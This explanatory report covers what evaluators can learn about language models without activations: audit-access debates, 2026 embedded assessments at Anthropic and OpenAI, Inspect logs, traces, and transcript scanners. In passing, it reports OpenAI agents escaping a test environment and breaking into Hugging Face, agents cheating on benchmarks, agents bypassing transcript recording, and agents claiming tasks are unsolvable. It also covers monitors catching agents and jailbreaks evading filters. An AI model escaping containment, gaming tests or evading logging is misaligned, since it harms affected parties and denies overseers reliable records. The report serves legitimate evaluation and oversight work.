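# Evaluating language models from logs and outputs when activations are not accessible

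## What can an evaluator see of a language model, and what stays hidden?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Developers, governments and independent laboratories evaluate these models to learn what they can do, whether they refuse dangerous requests, and whether they deceive users. Most outside evaluators have black-box access, which means they send prompts through an interface and read the replies. Some interfaces also return probabilities or the model's written reasoning. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a reply, stay on the developer's servers. An evaluator with white-box access can read both the activations and the weights, which are the numbers set by training, and can usually change them.

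The difference matters because evaluators often have to determine why a model behaved as it did. A model may fail a test of dangerous chemistry because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge and withholds it, and the transcript can look the same in both cases.

### From prompt to reply

A program called a tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. A typical tokenizer splits the prompt "The capital of Australia is" into five tokens. The user knows what they typed but not always what the model received, because the developer may put its own instructions before the prompt.

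The model then looks up a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "is" can include information from "Australia". A small network then transforms each position separately. Each layer's output vectors are called activations. For this five-token prompt, a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers produces 5 × 80 × 8,192, or about 3.3 million, numbers, even counting only one vector per token and layer, and the outside user receives none of them.

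After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. Suppose that the logits for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are 14, 12 and 10, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

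Here that gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Their logarithms, the log-probabilities, are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. The gaps between the log-probabilities equal the gaps between the logits, but the logits' overall level is lost, since logits of 114, 112 and 110 would give the same probabilities. So even an interface that returned every log-probability would return slightly less information than the model computed in its last step. Most interfaces that return log-probabilities return them for only a handful of the most likely tokens.

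Finally, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a "temperature" that sharpens or flattens the distribution. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. A user with text-only access who receives "Canberra" cannot tell from that word that "Sydney" had a chance of nearly 12 percent. The user could estimate that figure by sampling the same prompt a hundred times, with a standard error of about three percentage points. A user who can also see log-probabilities can get it from a single call.

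Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps and call tools such as a browser or a command line. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that turn the model into an agent. The evaluation harness is the software that runs a model or agent on a set of tasks, records each run and scores it. The log of an agent's run can fill hundreds of pages, but it records only the model's inputs and outputs at each step, not the activations computed in its layers.

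### What researchers read from activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the hidden part, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys it at length. Its simplest tool is the logit lens. A researcher takes the activation vector from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally comes after the last layer, which gives a ranking of next tokens as if the model had stopped there. For the Australian prompt, the lens might show "Sydney" ranked first halfway through the layers and "Canberra" ranked first only near the end. Neither the reply nor the final log-probabilities would show that change.

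A linear probe is a simple classifier, a weighted sum with a threshold, that a researcher fits to a layer's activations on labelled texts, such as true and false statements. If the probe classifies new texts correctly, the layer carries information about the label in an easily readable form. The model may not use that information, however, and Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

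A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rebuild each of the language model's activation vectors as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. Many entries respond to a recognisable topic or situation, so a researcher can list which of them were active on a given prompt. Barez and colleagues describe several known faults in these dictionaries: entries that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

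An evaluator without activations cannot inspect or change a model's internal representations. Suppose a model refuses a request and the evaluator suspects it refused because the prompt looked like a test. With activations, the evaluator could check whether some representation of "this is a test" was active at the moment of refusal, and suppress it to see whether the refusal goes away. An evaluator who has only text can vary the prompt or ask the model whether this was the reason, but the model's answer is also sampled text.

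An evaluator who can see activations may still misunderstand the model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of interpretability, and they consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Levels of access

An evaluator's access to a language model can range from a chat window to a copy of the weights, with several levels in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies these levels with terms from software testing. A black-box auditor can only send queries and study the outputs. A grey-box auditor also gets limited inside information, such as sampling probabilities or a few activations. A white-box auditor has the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model. Other writers use "black-box"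 more broadly, to cover anything an interface returns as output, including log-probabilities. The broader sense suits this report because log-probabilities describe only the final result of the model's computation.

| Access | What the evaluator receives | Questions it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sampled replies | What does the model answer, how often, and how does the answer shift with the wording? |
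| Text with log-probabilities | Replies, plus the log-probabilities of some tokens | How close did another answer come? Did a change of prompt move the odds even though the reply stayed the same? |
| Visible reasoning | The chain of thought written before the answer, raw or summarised | Which steps does the model write down? Do they mention a hint, a test or a plan to mislead? |
| Fine-tuning | A version of the model further trained on the evaluator's examples | Does an ability appear after a little training that prompting never drew out? How easily do refusals wear off? |
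| Remotely served activations | Activations for chosen inputs, and the effect of changing them, while the weights stay on the host's server | Can a probe find a given property in a given layer? Does altering an activation alter the reply? |
| Full weights | Everything above, plus gradients and a copy to keep | Which inputs, found by systematic search, break the model? Which components produce a behaviour? |

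The rows are not a strict ranking of access. A company may let customers fine-tune a model but hide its reasoning, or show the reasoning but withhold log-probabilities.

A host can serve a model's activations remotely without giving researchers a copy of the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) does this for models whose weights are already public, so it does not give access to any closed model. Researchers write code with NNsight, a programming library for reading or changing activations while a model runs, and NDIF executes that code on its own servers. This lets researchers who lack the hardware for a very large model study its internals. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for the full version of this arrangement, in which an auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

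"Outside-the-box" access concerns the developer more than the model. It covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. An auditor can have a great deal of this access without seeing any activations, so what a company calls "deep access" may not include them.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need access to more than a model's outputs, partly because nobody can test every possible input. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. These include jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). Gradients indicate how a small change to the input would raise or lower the score of a harmful reply, so auditors can use them to search for failures instead of relying on chance.

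Black-box auditors also cannot test a system's components separately. If a product refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If it comes from the filter, the model may answer the request once somebody finds a way past the filter.

The choice of test questions also affects the result. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while bias persists in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the tests can make this worse by correcting the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. Casper and colleagues add that explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable, and that fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that do not appear under ordinary prompting.

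Developers object that access on this scale would leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose protecting those secrets with interfaces that run an auditor's code without releasing the weights, secure rooms, and legal duties like those that auditors in other industries already accept. They also report that Google, when it lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, claimed that input-output testing would always be better than direct access to source code. They call that claim unsubstantiated.

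The points about the search space and separable parts are close to matters of logic. The point about developers who tune a model to the test is a weaker argument for white-box access specifically, since a developer who knows which probe an auditor will use could in principle tune against that too. Experiments have since measured how much better auditors do in practice with activations.

Writing about regulation, Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Such access yields evidence that is clearly attributable to the system under audit, because the auditor sent the input and the system returned the output. Source code and training data leave room for dispute about what the finished system does. Cen and Alur name four further advantages of black-box audits. The developer does not have to reveal proprietary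 algorithms or data. The same audit works on systems of different design and still works when the developer changes the training. It costs less, so auditors can repeat it continually and at scale. They can also run it before deployment, on hypothetical cases.

To decide how much more access an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. One of their cases is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The null hypothesis might be that a tool selects men and women at the same rate. An auditor could test this without activations by submitting applications, measuring the gap in selection rates, and calculating how probable so large a gap would be if the null hypothesis were true. The threshold for rejecting the hypothesis determines how often the auditor would wrongly accuse a fair tool. The null hypothesis works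 like a legal presumption, so whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. Once the parties agree on these terms, they can calculate what evidence the audit requires and therefore what access the auditor needs.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not enough in every context. Auditors cannot learn from it what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and Cen and Alur recommend adding other sources, such as log-probabilities. The papers disagree about the highest levels of access. Cen and Alur hold that auditors often do not need access to the whole learning pipeline, because a procedure meant to work for many systems cannot be tailored to the peculiarities of each. Casper and colleagues want more access wherever the stakes require more scrutiny.

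How much an evaluator needs to see depends largely on the kind of audit. A law about selection rates concerns outputs, so black-box tests give direct evidence of compliance, provided the system tested is the one the public uses. When an auditor is looking for a hidden trigger or an ability that the model withholds, the behaviour in question has not occurred in any test, and the case for examining the model's internals is much stronger. Safety evaluations of the largest models deal mostly with questions of this second kind.

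### What outside evaluators receive in 2026

Evaluators have gained more access since those papers appeared, but mostly not to models' internals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators have typically tested checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, through a programming interface. They have been able to test models that ordinary customers can't use, such as unreleased models and variants without the usual refusals. This lets them observe a wider range of behaviour, but they still can't inspect the model's layers.

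In 2026, evaluators began working more closely with developers through embedded assessments, in which they work inside a developer's offices with access to its systems, staff and documents. The first was in March, when a staff member from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could read records of what the agents had done but, as Charnock and colleagues note, could not query the model involved. In that respect they had less than black-box access, which would have let them try new inputs.

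In September the heads of both companies promised more access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Such access could include activations, since some employees of these companies study them, but whether it does depends on the terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, says that the company has begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. This suggests that METR could read activations if the risk assessors can, but the reports don't describe the assessors or their tools in enough detail to confirm it. The reports also disagree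 about access to model architecture. CNA reports that METR may have to redact certain architectural details from what it publishes, while NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) reports that architecture is off limits altogether. An evaluator who isn't allowed to know how the layers fit together would have trouble interpreting activations, even with permission to read them.

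OpenAI's terms are more explicit. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The resources on offer, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff. "Checkpoints" is ambiguous. A checkpoint is a file of weights, but assessors with permission to use one may only be allowed to send it prompts.

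METR's access to OpenAI's models appears to consist mostly of outputs and records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's wording, under which METR may sample from checkpoints of the company's largest reinforcement learning run and see the records of training, testing and monitoring. This gives METR outputs from one model at many points in its training, which no public interface offers. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has similar access to selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and flagged behaviour. Its pilot puts six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026).

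Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gives the fullest account of its access terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read raw chains of thought, safety documents and many transcripts. Transluce does not list activations, and it says the access is not comparable to an employee's. The raw chains of thought are still a useful addition to what customers get. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which access to an agent's reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52 to 80 percent.

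Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, is the exception. OpenAI says that Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* (2026), reports from Goodfire's announcement that the access includes internal signals during training and that the work will examine the model's internal computations. This almost certainly means activations or quantities derived from them, though Mother Jones complains with some justification in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that nobody has defined "deep access".

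Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, to help them monitor and debug training, and the company will publish some of what it learns. To Mowshowitz, this looks much like contract work. The work is useful, but outsiders who want an independent verdict on whether a model is deceptive will have to look to Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. The published terms give none of the three a stated right to access activations.

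Most of the public criticism has been about assessors' access to OpenAI's employees and internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In October, METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies the same questions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal.

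## What does an evaluation harness record and display?

Outside evaluators work mostly from logs of a model's inputs and outputs, so what they can learn depends on what their software recorded. Inspect, an open-source evaluation harness, is a good main example because its developers publish detailed documentation of its log format. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, created Inspect and develops it with Meridian Labs.

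### Dataset, solver and scorer

An evaluation in Inspect has three parts. The UK AI Security Institute's introductory page, *Inspect*, illustrates them with the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a person understands that others can hold false beliefs.

The dataset is a table of samples, each with an input and a target. In one sample, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket, Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the target is "pantry" because she moved it herself.

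The solver produces the answer. The simplest solver sends the input to the model and collects the reply. The Sally-Anne example chains three solvers. The first adds a request for step-by-step reasoning, the second calls the model, and the third has the model criticise its own answer. An agent's scaffold is also a solver.

The scorer compares the result with the target, either by matching text or by using a model to grade it. The Sally-Anne example uses a model because the replies are several sentences long.

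A wrong score can therefore come from any of the three parts or from the model, and the evaluator needs the log to identify which one caused it.

### Inside the log file

Inspect writes one log for each task it runs. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the top level of the log records the task, the model, the solvers and their settings, the token counts, the overall results and a status. Evaluators should check the status first, because an interrupted run also leaves a log. Below the top level, the log has one entry for each sample, with its input, output, target and score, and the events that occurred while the sample ran.

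An event is a timestamped record of one thing that happened, such as a call to the model, a call to a tool, or a command in the sandbox (the isolated computer on which an agent works). The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event* lists the fields of each event type. The invented run below uses simplified versions of those fields. In this sample, an agent has to add up the refunds in refunds.csv, and the target is "1242.00".

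| Step | Event | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | Input: the instructions and the question. Tools on offer: read_file. Temperature: 0. Output: a request to run read_file on refunds.csv. |
| 2 | Tool call | Function: read_file. Argument: refunds.csv. Error: file not found. |
| 3 | Model call | Input: everything so far, including the error. Output: a request to run read_file on data/refunds.csv. |
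| 4 | Tool call | Function: read_file. Argument: data/refunds.csv. Result: 38 rows of dates and amounts. Truncation: none. |
| 5 | Model call | Input: everything so far. Output: "The refunds come to 1,242." |
| 6 | Score | Value: incorrect. Extracted answer: "1,242". Target: "1242.00". Explanation: the full reply. |

The log shows that the model can add up a column of numbers, though someone who saw only the score might conclude otherwise. Step 1 contains the instructions that the evaluator's software gave the model, and they never mentioned a data folder. Step 2 shows which call failed. Step 6 shows that the scorer reached its verdict by comparing two spellings of the same number as text and finding them different.

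Step 6 is this informative only if the scorer is written to record the details. A custom scorer that returns only "incorrect" leaves no record of what it compared. When the grader is a model, it writes the explanation, which might not describe how it reached its verdict.

The log doesn't show why the model tried the data folder in step 3 rather than another folder. Running the sample fifty times would show how often the model picks that folder, but not why. The reply contains no working, so an evaluator can't tell whether the model added up all 38 amounts or reached the total some other way. The log also doesn't show whether the model recognised the task as a test or, without log-probabilities, how close it came to giving a different total.

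Even the events are an incomplete copy of what passed between the software and the model. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. For the rest, the log holds Inspect's own version of the messages. An evaluator who suspects an error in the conversion between the raw messages and Inspect's version has to turn on full logging before the run. For most providers, the log also records the provider's identifier for each request, so an evaluator can ask the provider about a particular call.

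Harnesses limit what they store partly because logs can get very large. An agent's software resends the whole conversation at every call. If each of 100 calls adds one message, a log that stored every input in full would hold 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, only 100 of them distinct. Newer versions of Inspect store repeated messages once and compress the file better. The UK AI Security Institute says these changes make logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

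### From one transcript to a table of thousands

Inspect's log viewer runs in a browser. An evaluator clicks on a sample to see its message history, scoring and any extra data that the tools recorded, such as the web addresses a search tool visited. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* recommends filtering for samples marked incorrect and comparing the extracted answers with the targets. It gives the example of a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers, which is the same fault as in the refund run. The viewer can also group repeated runs of the same sample to show whether a model always fails a question or fails it only sometimes.

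For larger analyses, Inspect converts logs into data frames, which are tables that software can sort, filter and join. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Dataframes* describes four types, with one row per log, sample, message or event. An analyst would use the log table to compare models and the event table to count failed tool calls. Shared identifiers link the tables, so a single database query can retrieve every sample that a given company's models answered.

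The tables omit some fields unless the analyst requests them. By default, the sample table includes the value of each score but not the extracted answer or the explanation, so it would list the refund run as "incorrect" without showing that a comma caused that score.

Inspect Viz draws charts from these data frames. According to Meridian Labs, its ready-made views include scores by task with confidence intervals, success rate against the number of tokens allowed, and scores with and without some factor, such as a hint in the prompt. Meridian Labs' guide to links explains how a point on a chart can link to the published log, or to a single message or event within it. These links make it easier to check a surprising result against the transcripts behind it. Other tools, such as Inspect Scout and Docent, search transcripts in bulk for given behaviours.

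### The same run as a production trace

Companies that run agents for customers also keep records, mainly to find faults and control costs. The usual form is a trace made of spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, with a name, a start, an end and some attributes. It also carries the identifier of the span that started it, its parent, so software can draw the whole trace as a tree. As a trace, the refund run might look like this:

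```
invoke_agent refund-agent          9.8 s
├── chat example-model             2.1 s
├── execute_tool read_file         0.1 s   error
├── chat example-model             1.9 s
├── execute_tool read_file         0.1 s
└── chat example-model             5.4 s
```

The names follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises the records running software emits, so that suppliers label the same facts the same way. In April 2024, the project formed a group to standardise records of calls to generative AI models, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). The group has since extended the conventions to cover agents, tools and the results of quality checks.

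A model call's span can record the provider, the model requested, the model that responded, the token counts and the reason the reply ended. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording the content of prompts and replies opt-in, because it is likely to contain private data. With the default settings, an auditor would see the tree above and some counts, but not the name of the missing file or the figure 1,242. Companies that do keep the text often store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. Greptime says the specification recommends this for sensitive or high-volume systems. An auditor may then have permission to read the trace but not the messages.

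Traces can also break when a request passes from one system to another. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Unless the agent sends its trace identifier with the request, the tool's server starts a separate trace that is hard to match to the agent's. Conventions for MCP now cover this case, and when both sides follow them, the server's span appears beneath the agent's.

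OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August the repository had no official release and the status was still "Development". Older software still emits the older names by default, so two companies can both claim to follow OpenTelemetry while one records the provider under "gen_ai.system" and the other under "gen_ai.provider.name".

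### How far can formats be exchanged?

Inspect also groups events into nested spans, so its logs are fairly easy to convert into traces. Sinha's *Tracking and Debugging AI Safety Evaluations with Inspect AI and MLflow* describes a package that does this for MLflow, a widely used tool for tracking machine-learning experiments. The package turns every evaluation event into a span, and the scores appear beside the traces. It also saves the full Inspect log with the run, so no information is lost. A similar package streams Inspect runs into Weave, the tracing tool from Weights & Biases.

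LangSmith, from LangChain, and Phoenix, from Arize, were built for tracing applications. Like Weave and MLflow, both accept traces sent through OpenTelemetry, so users can move the tree of calls between products. The attributes are harder to transfer because their names can differ. For example, Phoenix uses a separate set of names called OpenInference, so users have to map its fields for messages and tools onto OpenTelemetry's.

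Turning a production trace into an Inspect log is harder because some of the information an Inspect log holds never existed. A customer's request has no target answer, and the trace usually does not describe a dataset or a scorer. If the company did not capture message text, no converter can restore it. Reading transcripts does not require a complete conversion. Meridian Labs' *Transcript API* shows that Inspect Scout reads either Inspect logs or a general database of transcripts, so text from another system can go into the database without first being converted to an Inspect log.

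Tools can exchange records of calls and timings well today. They can also exchange message text if somebody has kept it, but an evaluation's setup mostly stays with the harness that created it.

### What a common format makes possible

Evaluators who keep complete outputs can rescore them without rerunning the model. In the refund case, they would fix the scorer to ignore commas and decimal zeros, then apply it to the stored reply, which would now be marked correct. They would need a new run to see what the model would do with a different prompt or tool.

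An evaluator can also correct a score by hand. Inspect then recalculates the totals and keeps a record of the old value, who made the change and why. This history covers changes made through Inspect's editing functions. The UK AI Security Institute also documents how to alter a log directly and write it back, so a log with an empty edit history may still have been changed.

A common format also allows better comparisons between models. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 76. Based on the totals alone, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. But the logs record which questions each model got right. If the second model got all of the first model's 70 right and six more, a sign test on those six disagreements gives a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent. Sinha's package includes a function that matches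 the samples in two logs and runs significance tests. The comparison is fair only if both models had the same prompts, tools and limits, which the logs also record.

An evaluator can also let other people check the work, either by publishing the logs with a viewer as an ordinary website or by exporting a run's configuration so that others can repeat it. Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that retrying or rescoring a log runs code named in the log. Reading or viewing the log does not run that code. An auditor who receives logs from the company under audit can therefore read them freely, but should rescore them only with code they have inspected, preferably on an isolated machine. The provider's request identifiers offer some protection against invented transcripts, if the provider is willing to confirm them and is not the company under audit.

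### Two meanings of "tracing"

Engineers who trace an agent record the calls it makes, while interpretability researchers also use "trace" to mean following a computation through the layers of a network. In causal tracing, a researcher gives a model a prompt such as "The capital of Australia is" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the prompt again with noise added to the vectors for "Australia", so that the model no longer answers "Canberra". Next, the researcher repeats the noisy run many times, restoring the saved activation at one position and layer each time. If a restored activation brings back "Canberra", it carries information the answer depends on.

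A production trace of the same prompt would contain one span, with the prompt, the reply, the token counts and the time taken. Greptime writes that agent spans "crack open" the black box of an agent's reasoning. They do open up the scaffold, which matters when an agent makes forty calls and something goes wrong at the thirtieth. Every model call is still a single closed span. (Inspect's documentation adds to the confusion by using "tracing" for its tools that diagnose runtime faults in the harness.)

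In 2020, Ian Tenney and colleagues at Google released the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Google later renamed the Learning Interpretability Tool. It displays a model's behaviour in a browser through a set of linked views. A researcher writes a short wrapper that declares what the model returns, and LIT shows only the views that those outputs support.

| View | What the model has to return |
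|---|---|
| Table of examples, or two models side by side | Text |
| Effect of swapping one word for another | Text |
| Attribution with LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple formula to the changes in the answer's score | A probability or score for the answer |
| Attribution with gradients, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in each token's vector | Gradients |
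| Display of how much each position draws on each earlier one | Attention weights |
| Map that places examples with similar internal vectors close together | Activations |

An evaluator with a text-only interface can get only the first two rows of the table. They can get the third with log-probabilities or repeated sampling, but the last three require access to the model's internals. This restriction mattered little in 2020, when researchers typically loaded small models such as BERT onto their own machines and could get everything in the table. It became serious as the strongest models moved behind commercial interfaces.

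In 2024 Google offered LIT with Gemma, a family of models with public weights, and added a view that highlights which parts of a prompt most influenced a chosen part of the reply. The view calculates this from gradients, so it works on Gemma but not on a closed model that returns only text.

### What logs commonly miss

A log can accurately record everything the evaluator's software did and still omit facts that affected the result. For example, the provider may add text to the prompt, and even the raw record holds only the request that Inspect sent. If the evaluator's prompt is 140 tokens long and the provider reports 900, the provider has probably added something, but the evaluator can't tell from the count what it was, and a provider could leave its own text out of the total. Some services also keep the conversation on their own servers, so each request contains only the newest message,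 and the evaluator's log of that request may not contain everything the model read.

The model itself may also change. An evaluator who requests "gpt-4o" may receive a reply from "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that software record the exact name of the model that responded. The provider supplies that name, so if it alters the weights, the safety filters or the numerical precision without changing the name, the log will not show the change. The evaluator can detect it only by testing the model's behaviour. Some substitutions are recorded. Inspect counts the calls that a fallback model served in place of the one requested, and an evaluator who ignores this count could attribute one model's answers to another.

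Many providers hide the chain of thought or return only a summary, so the log may contain a token count in place of the reasoning. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has a field for the number of output tokens a model used for reasoning. If a reply used 180 output tokens, 50 of them for reasoning, the evaluator knows how long the reasoning was but cannot read it.

Repeating a run does not guarantee the same reply. A log can record the temperature and the seed, the number that starts the random draw, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but replies can still differ. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect how the hardware rounds its sums. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one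 the model produces, and every later step of an agent's run may then differ. The log does not record the other customers' requests. In practice, evaluators repeat each sample and report the spread of results.

The harness also discards some data. Inspect cuts the recorded output of sandbox commands to 100 lines. The harness may also shorten a long tool result before passing it to the model, in which case the log records how many bytes were removed. Bugs in the harness can leave larger gaps in the log. One recent fix listed by the UK AI Security Institute stops agent commands from bypassing transcript recording. If a command is missing from the log of a run that predates the fix, that is weaker evidence that the agent never issued it.

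## How are thousands of transcripts read, and how is the reading checked?

A large evaluation produces more text than people can read. At ten minutes each, 1,247 transcripts would take one person about five working weeks. Evaluators therefore read a sample themselves and leave the rest to scanners, which are automatic checks for a given behaviour. Some scanners search for fixed words, and others send a language model a question about the transcript. Both kinds make mistakes, so evaluators also have to measure how often a scanner is wrong.

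### Finding refusals in a hacking test

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines the working practices of several evaluators into one procedure. One contributor was the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains that CAISI had built similar tools to catch agents cheating on its own tests. The running example in *Seven Simple Steps* is Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from security competitions. In each task, an agent has to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden string called a flag.

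The first step is to decide what the analysis is for. Dubois and colleagues wanted to check whether the Cybench scores could be trusted before interpreting them. They also wrote down the test conditions: ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a Linux machine with a command line and Python. The second step is to put the logs in a database and remove runs that never finished, which left them with 1,247 transcripts from four models.

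Step three is to read some of the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest picking runs that look odd, such as successes after suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly hit their limit, or failures on easy tasks by a model that solved hard ones. In the low-scoring Cybench runs, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. To see how common this was, they wrote a scanner that searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry".

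The keyword scanner found a few refusals, but a manual check showed that it was not good enough. Models worded their refusals in many ways, especially across generations, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words. An agent that stops working may not use any of them either. False matches are also likely, since "dangerous" may describe a line of code in a security task.

Step four is to replace the broad question with one that can be answered with a scanner. "Can I trust this evaluation?" became "Are the failures due to refusals?" The signals to look for are direct refusals, which use words like "I'm not able to", and indirect refusals, which show up as evasion or irrelevant activity.

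For step five, building the scanner, Dubois and colleagues had a language model classify each transcript as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. In a partial refusal, the agent objected but still made real progress. The scanner had to read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In trials on ten transcripts and then ten more, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to clarify the scanner's role.

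Step six is to validate the scanner against human labels. The usual measures are precision, the share of flagged transcripts that show the behaviour, and recall, the share of true cases that the scanner flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On 400 samples, the refusal scanner scored 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal occurred and chose the right category 99 percent of the time.

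This result is impressive but calls for caution. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model but later credits the score to Sonnet 4. A researcher on the project supplied the labels, on the grounds that refusals are relatively objective. While reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. They widened "indirect refusal" to include these cases and ran the scanner on the validation set again. A validation set that has helped shape the definition is no longer an independent test. The wider definition may also count some honest failures as refusals, since an agent can sincerely conclude that a puzzle is broken.

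Step seven is to use the results. An evaluator could rerun the samples that ended in refusal, compare refusals across models, or test whether refusals predict failure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends first counting how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If agents cheat almost only in runs they fail, the cheating can't have raised the scores much.

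### How Inspect Scout produces a finding

Dubois and colleagues built their scanners in Inspect Scout, which supports both kinds. A pattern scanner can search the tool results for "command not found" and list every program that an agent tried to run but did not have. Meridian Labs' *Examples* advises using patterns wherever they work, because they are faster and cheaper. For refusals, it suggests running a keyword scanner first and passing the hits to a language model. This removes false alarms, but it can't recover refusals that the keyword scanner missed, because the language model is given only the hits. Missed refusals were the keyword scanner's main fault on Cybench.

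Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* describes the fixed structure of the prompt that a language-model scanner sends to the model. The prompt contains the transcript, with its messages numbered M1, M2 and so on, followed by the evaluator's question. It also contains instructions to explain the answer, citing message numbers, and to give the answer on the last line in a set format. In the *LLM Scanner* example, a user asks for help with hacking into a neighbour's WiFi and the assistant declines. The scanner model answers "yes" to the question of whether the assistant refused, and explains that the refusal is in M2. Scout stores the answer, the explanation and a link to that message.

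These links let an evaluator check a positive finding in seconds. They help much less with missed cases, because a scanner that finds nothing usually has no message to cite. Somebody has to read transcripts the scanner didn't flag to catch those cases.

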